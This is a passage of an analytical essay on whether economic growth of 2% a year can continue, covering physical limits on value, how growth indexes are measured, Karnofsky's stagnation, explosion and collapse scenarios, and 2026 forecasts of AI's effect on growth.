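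The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord raised a different difficulty in 2009, in a comment on Hanson's post. He accepted that a region of space probably has finitely many distinguishable states, though he called this a conjecture. A finite set of finite values must have a largest member, but Ord pointed out that this does not establish how large that maximum is or how quickly it rises as the region grows. He added that some arrangement of matter might have infinite value.

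His point about size applies equally to Sandberg and Manheim's conclusion that value is finite. They reason that if the world has finitely many possible states, the best of them is a finite number of steps above the worst. Any finite list has a best item, so value can have a ceiling without a new constant of nature that sets a maximum value per atom. This answers people who find a ceiling bizarre because it seems to require such a constant. But the proof doesn't establish how high the ceiling is, so we can't compare it with 10^70 or conclude that 2% growth would reach it within ten thousand years, or even ten million.

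Ord's question about how the maximum value grows with size also matters for dividing value by the number of atoms. Karnofsky's perfect year adds up value across separate people, but a single mind with a million times the computing power of a human brain might have a life more than a million times as good as a human's. For example, the galaxy has enough ordinary matter for about 10^41 human brains. If the value of a mind rose with the square of its size, one mind made from all of that matter would be worth 10^82 human lives, or roughly 10^72 world economies, which exceeds what 8,200 years of 2% growth would require. There is no evidence for such a rule, and a mind as wide as the galaxy would be impractical because a signal would need 100,000 years to cross it. Still, large gains from size remain possible under known physics.

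Without a figure from physics, the second step rests on intuition, and intuitions about distant economies have often been wrong. Output per head in the United States is more than 150 times what it was in ancient societies, and an Egyptian farmer told to expect this would have had no idea what the extra output could consist of. His disbelief would have been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Karnofsky's would have to be wrong by much more, because in his last scenario every atom is already a person, and each person has a year about 5 × 10^27 times as good as an average one today. This is a good reason to bet, though not proof, that growth reaches a limit before that point, provided that the growth is in value.

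### Growth that is “really real”

Karnofsky imposes that condition by stipulating “really real” growth. Official growth figures need not meet it, and one of his critics argued that they could rise forever while nothing improved. The critic's example has two goods that take turns in fashion. Suppose the village from the earlier sections makes red and blue hats. The colour in fashion costs $2 and the other costs $1, and the villagers buy 100 fashionable hats a year and no others. The critic claimed that measured output doubles each time the fashion changes.

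Whether it does depends on the formula. Statisticians measure real growth with a volume index, which compares the quantities of two years at the same prices. The draft chapter for the international standard on national accounts, United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, describes three main kinds:

- A Laspeyres index uses the earlier year's prices. When fashion moves from red to blue, the 100 blue hats count at their old price of $1, so output falls from $200 to $100 and the index halves.
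- A Paasche index uses the later year's prices. The blue hats now count at $2 and last year's red hats at $1, so the index doubles.
- A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the other two, the square root of 1/2 × 2. It stays at 1.

Statistical offices usually chain their indexes, comparing each year with the one before and multiplying the results together. After ten changes of fashion, the villagers are buying red hats again at the original prices. A chained Laspeyres index would show that output had fallen to a thousandth of its starting level, a chained Paasche index that it had grown a thousandfold, and a chained Fisher index that it had not changed. The critic's claim is therefore true only of the chained Paasche index. The United States uses a chained Fisher index for its output figures, so the changes of fashion would not affect them.

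The United Nations draft warns that chaining gives worse results when changes in prices and quantities later reverse, and says a Fisher index should handle fluctuations better. It still recommends annual chaining, because the main causes of long-run change, such as technological progress and rising incomes, seldom reverse. Fashion cycles are therefore a weak reason to distrust the growth of the past two centuries. Even a Fisher index can show a false gain or loss after a cycle through three or more states, although it exactly cancels a swing between two.

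Comparisons over long periods have a deeper problem that better formulas would not fix. The draft notes that old prices become less relevant until using them is unacceptable, and that new products keep replacing old ones. Chaining helps because neighbouring years share most of their products, but the first and last of 8,200 years might share none. A growth factor of 3 × 10^70 would then come from multiplying 8,200 small comparisons, each made at the prices of its own time, without any direct comparison between the first year's goods and the last year's.

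The price of Karnofsky's experience has the same weakness. At a dollar a loaf, $10^85 worth of bread would contain far more atoms than the galaxy, so no one could ever trade today's goods for the experience at that price. The $10^85 figure could only come from a long chain of comparisons, each between goods that existed at the same time.

Such a chain could also keep rising after value had almost stopped rising. On the curve 1 − 1/c, a person with twenty times subsistence income has 95% of the well-being that any income could bring. People on that curve would still give up 2% of their income for a 2% better selection of goods, since the lost income would matter as little to them as the improvement. Statisticians could record real growth of 2% a year for as long as the improvements continued, while well-being rose only from 95% towards 100%.

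Karnofsky's definition excludes this kind of growth, but it can make the measured rate very different from his 2%. If well-being follows the logarithm of income, a 2% rise from twenty times subsistence makes a life only about 0.7% better. Value per person would then already be growing at a third of the rate Karnofsky projects. Its growth would keep slowing even if incomes kept rising by 2% a year, because each rise would add the same small amount to a larger total.

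## What a distant limit says about this century

Karnofsky describes three ways 2% growth could end. In stagnation, the economy nears its maximum size and growth slows or stops, leaving people to argue over how to divide what they have. In an explosion, growth speeds up until the economy doubles every year, week or even hour, then ends when the economy reaches its maximum size. In a collapse, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic wipes out humanity or sets it back so far that it never regains today's growth rate. Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely outcome, because the long chart shows growth accelerating.

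### The 80 fastest centuries

Karnofsky also claims that this century will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. A century of 2% growth multiplies the economy by about 7.2, and 82 such centuries multiply it by 3 × 10^70. If the economy never shrinks and can't grow by more than that, at most 82 more centuries can grow as fast as this one. With the lower atom count from earlier, the limit is 79.

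Karnofsky notes an exception in a footnote. A collapse makes room for new growth, so an economy that lost six sevenths of its output every other century could grow by 2% a year in the centuries between and repeat this cycle indefinitely.

A place in the top 80 is more special the more centuries there are. If civilisation lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries, only one century in 125,000 can be in the top 80. If it lasts another 10,000 years, most of its remaining centuries could be in the top 80. The claim that this century is remarkable therefore also assumes that civilisation will last a very long time.

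The economy would reach the ceiling, growth by a factor of 10^70, after about 232 doublings. That would take 232 years at one doubling a year, or a little over 19 years at one a month. Karnofsky rounds these up to limits of about 250 and 20 years. Both limits are too high, because nobody could cross the galaxy to use its atoms in that time. The solar system's 10^57 or so atoms allow only about 190 doublings, so monthly doubling would have to stop after about 16 years. Yearly doubling could last about 190 years, and the stars within reach would add less than 20 more. Growth this fast could therefore use up most of the doublings that physics allows within a single century.

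### Why growth might come in a burst

Digital people could produce the quick burst of growth that Karnofsky's follow-up post predicts. Copying one requires only more hardware, with no need to raise and educate a child. The copies could do research, design better hardware and use it to run more copies. If they worked out which experiences were most worth having, they could all have them almost at once.

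The argument is persuasive if the important knowledge arrives within a short period, but weaker if there are thousands of separate discoveries to make, each harder than the last. In that case, more minds would produce more discoveries, but value per atom might still rise slowly.

Copying minds also doesn't speed up travel. A burst of growth could compress thousands of years of rising value per atom into decades, but spreading through the galaxy would take tens of thousands of years however much anyone knew. After a breakthrough, the economy would probably grow very fast and then expand slowly for a long time.

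### What the ceiling leaves open

A ceiling on value means that growth at today's rate is temporary. It takes further premises to show that this growth will end soon, that it will end by speeding up, or that AI will be the cause. Someone who knew only that it must end within 82 centuries, and considered each century equally likely, would give it about a 1% chance of ending in the next hundred years.

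A different rule of thumb gives a much higher number. Growth of a few percent a year has lasted about 200 years. If today is a random moment in the whole period of such growth, there is a one in three chance that it will end within another century and only about a 2% chance that it will last more than 8,200 years. This rule is crude, since it ignores everything economists know. But it shows that the limit set by the number of atoms adds little to the case for an early end. That limit rules out only the 2% chance of growth lasting more than 8,200 years, while the one in three chance comes almost entirely from how recently fast growth began.

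Some readers of the first post made a similar point by asking Karnofsky to call them in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he gives two reasons for thinking on this scale. He wants to do as much good as possible, and he expects far more people to live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations. Actions today might affect all of them, for example by reducing the risk of extinction. He also thinks people mistake the conditions of the past few generations for a stable arrangement. To an observer who had watched the Earth for billions of years, cars and skyscrapers would seem to have arrived a moment ago, and a few thousand more years of growth would also seem brief.

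These are good reasons to care about when growth ends, and to be less surprised if it ends soon, but they don't show that it will end soon. A change 5,000 years from now is close on the scale of the Earth's history but too far away to plan for.

Another objection, which is mostly right, is that stagnation, explosion and collapse cover nearly every outcome, so predicting that one of them will happen says very little. Growth can only slow down, speed up or stay the same, and Karnofsky has ruled out only the last. He also adds that something else might happen. If growth drifted down to 1% over the next thousand years, his prediction would come true, though nobody would have needed to prepare. The list is useful only with probabilities and dates attached, and for those he relies on economic history and technology.

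### Is growth speeding up?

The historical evidence comes mainly from *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, in which David Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of world output over thousands of years. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the economy has on average doubled faster as it has grown. A feedback loop could explain this: more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people.

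In a simple version of such a loop, the growth rate g rises with output Y:

g = aY^b

Here a and b are constants. If b is zero, the growth rate stays constant. If b is positive, growth keeps accelerating, and output becomes infinite after 1/(b × g) years, where g is today's growth rate. With growth of 3% a year and b at 0.5, that takes about 67 years. Roodman's curve also reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean that growth speeds up until it meets physical limits. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance that world growth will reach 30% a year by 2043, whereas standard extrapolations give growth of about 3% a year or less.

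Critics doubt both the historical growth data and the curve fitted to it. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* discusses at length how well anyone can estimate growth rates in the distant past. Garfinkel also thought the past ten thousand years were too varied for a model with one variable and a few fixed parameters. A commenter on his post replied that forecasters often do better when they set aside the details of a case and rely on a broad pattern.

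A more serious problem is that the loop has weakened. People in rich countries have fewer children, so higher output no longer leads to more people, and world growth has not accelerated since the 1960s. AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more computers and run more AI workers on them. But a forecast that depends on this is a forecast about AI, and the historical curve gives it only modest support.

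In *A note on historical economic growth* (2021), Karnofsky considered what would follow if the curve were wrong. His best guess was that the data fit accelerating growth reasonably well but ambiguously. The main alternative is a series of "growth modes", in which farming and then industry each brought a faster rate. In a 2000 paper, Hanson extended that series and found that the next mode could begin within a century, with the economy doubling every two weeks or less. Even if the economy doubled only every two years, a mode that lasted twenty doublings would be over in forty years.

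Karnofsky concluded that his case would survive the change but be somewhat weaker. He admitted there are no strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Three modes give only two transitions to learn from, so Hanson's projection shows that another jump would have precedents but gives little indication of when it might come.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding uses physical limits to argue against expecting explosive economic growth. He notes that many technologies are already close to the best that physics allows and that world growth has slowed since its peak in the 1960s, so the fastest growth may be in the past. This is a fair warning against assuming that growth will face no obstacles before it reaches a distant limit. However, a limit on one technology matters less if people can switch to another, and humanity's energy use and computing power are still far below their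 physical limits.

Growth theory also supports the possibility of stagnation. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson noted that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years, while the growth rate of income per person has stayed constant. One explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. If so, economic growth will slow as slower population growth limits the supply of new researchers. He concluded that stagnation and an AI-driven growth explosion were both plausible.

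### The simmer scenario

One of Karnofsky's critics proposed a future in which growth falls to between 0.2% and 0.5% a year and stays there for 25,000 years. The critic took that period from the distance in light-years to the nearest other galaxy. Afterwards, the economy would grow as fast as it could spread to new galaxies. Karnofsky's summary defines stagnation as growth that "slows or ends", which would include this scenario, but he describes a stagnant economy as one that has essentially stopped growing.

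The critic's growth rates are too low. They fit about 10^57 atoms, which is the number in the solar system, although the scenario is about the whole galaxy. With the 10^70 atoms that Karnofsky used, an economy could sustain faster growth for the same 25,000 years:

| Atoms needed for one world economy | Published growth rate | Rate with 10^70 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.65% |
| 10^28 (one human body) | 0.26% | 0.39% |
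| 10^38 (every human body) | 0.17% | 0.30% |
| 10^50 (the whole Earth) | 0.06% | 0.18% |

Using the better estimate of 10^68 atoms lowers each corrected rate by only about 0.02 percentage points.

The 25,000 years are a bigger weakness. The nearest galaxy is a small companion of the Milky Way with few stars, and Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light-years away. If growth is spread over 2.5 million years, even the most generous case in the table allows only 0.006% a year, which doubles the economy in more than 10,000 years. And if Karnofsky is right about bursts, a civilisation that could reach the ceiling in a few centuries would be unlikely to spread its growth over 25,000 years.

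The critic is mainly interested in lock-in, the fixing of values and institutions that would produce the very stable civilisations in Karnofsky's thesis. At 0.2% annual growth, the economy doubles about every 350 years. The critic guesses that an invention as important as the computer would arrive every 500 years, or about 50 times over the 25,000 years. The critic argues that so much upheaval would make lock-in implausible and leave no century especially important.

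But economic change does not guarantee political change. The critic's figures imply growth of about 0.1% a year in the agricultural era, when the rule of the pharaohs lasted about three thousand years. A government with advanced AI might be much better at keeping power while its economy grew. The simmer scenario also does not refute Karnofsky's more modest claim. If growth soon falls to 0.3% and stays there, the few centuries of 2% growth will be even more unusual than he supposed.

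### AI and growth in late 2026

The case for explosive growth this century now depends mostly on AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect predictions from people in or close to the industry. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of 30% or more, and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for an economy that doubles in a year during the 2030s. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, reprints in *Import AI 477* a speech he gave in October at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told economists to expect significant and rapid change, and he believes the world is in the early stages of the singularity, a period of runaway technological progress.

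Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works, has also published less dramatic numbers. Its *What will our economic future look like?* describes three scenarios and doesn't call any of them a forecast. AI has about the same effect as the internet in the modest scenario and a larger effect than the railways in the substantial scenario. In the extreme scenario, AI systems that improve themselves transform the economy. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives figures for US output, which starts at about $31 trillion in January 2026. By January 2030 it reaches $33.6 trillion without AI (average growth of 2.0% a year), $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario (2.4%), $36.3 trillion in the substantial scenario (4.1%) and $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario (9.4%).

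In a survey published in March 2026, the median economist and the median employee of an AI company both expected growth of about 2.5% a year, which is near the low end. Fast growth need not come before a disaster. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

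Moll and Imas think AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. In their view, though, such growth requires AI to automate the whole economy quickly, including research. People must also keep buying what the machines make, firms must invest, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much. Any of these conditions could fail, but they are not independent, because if AI did automate research, fast automation elsewhere would become more likely.

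The village bakery shows why partial automation might raise output less than expected. Suppose a loaf takes ten steps of an hour each, and machines make nine of them instantaneous. The baker can now produce ten times as many loaves, but no more until somebody speeds up the tenth step. A tenfold rise spread over 15 years is growth of 16.6% a year, while over 50 years it is only 4.7%. Bottlenecks like this limit the total gain, and the speed of adoption determines whether growth looks explosive.

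Recent growth models disagree about how long such bottlenecks would last. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that tasks that improve slowly hold back growth even when AI can automate both production and research. Davidson and colleagues find that runaway growth is still possible if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls Davidson's conditions for explosive growth from automated AI research "demanding".

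Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect people and organisations to be the main bottleneck in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agree that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks whose answers are easy to check, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for one of their tests. Narayanan adds that companies where AI writes nearly all the code have sped up their releases only moderately. Even if AI could do every clearly specified task, he expects people to be needed for the hard-to-specify work between tasks. This describes the present well, but is less certain to hold for a whole century, since much of that work could become easier for AI.

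AI's measured effects on the economy are still small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The first figure is low because the US imports most of the equipment. Both figures cover extra spending and leave out any gains in productivity. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

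Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI could have caused it, though they expect large effects eventually. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* also argues that, after adjusting for the business cycle, the headline rate of about 2.5% a year is not evidence of a technology boom. EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity* points out that even if AI were responsible, a lasting rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% would be substantial but not unprecedented.

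These figures are evidence against predictions of an explosion by now, but much weaker evidence about the 2040s or later. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and its contribution doubled annually, it would add more than 10 points within seven years, though nobody has shown that it will double like that. Moll and Imas limit their scepticism to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, while Karnofsky's claim covers the whole century. Even Moll and Imas's baseline growth of 4% to 5%, if it lasted, would bring the economy to one world-size economy per atom in about 3,200 to 4,000 years, roughly half the time it would take at 2%.
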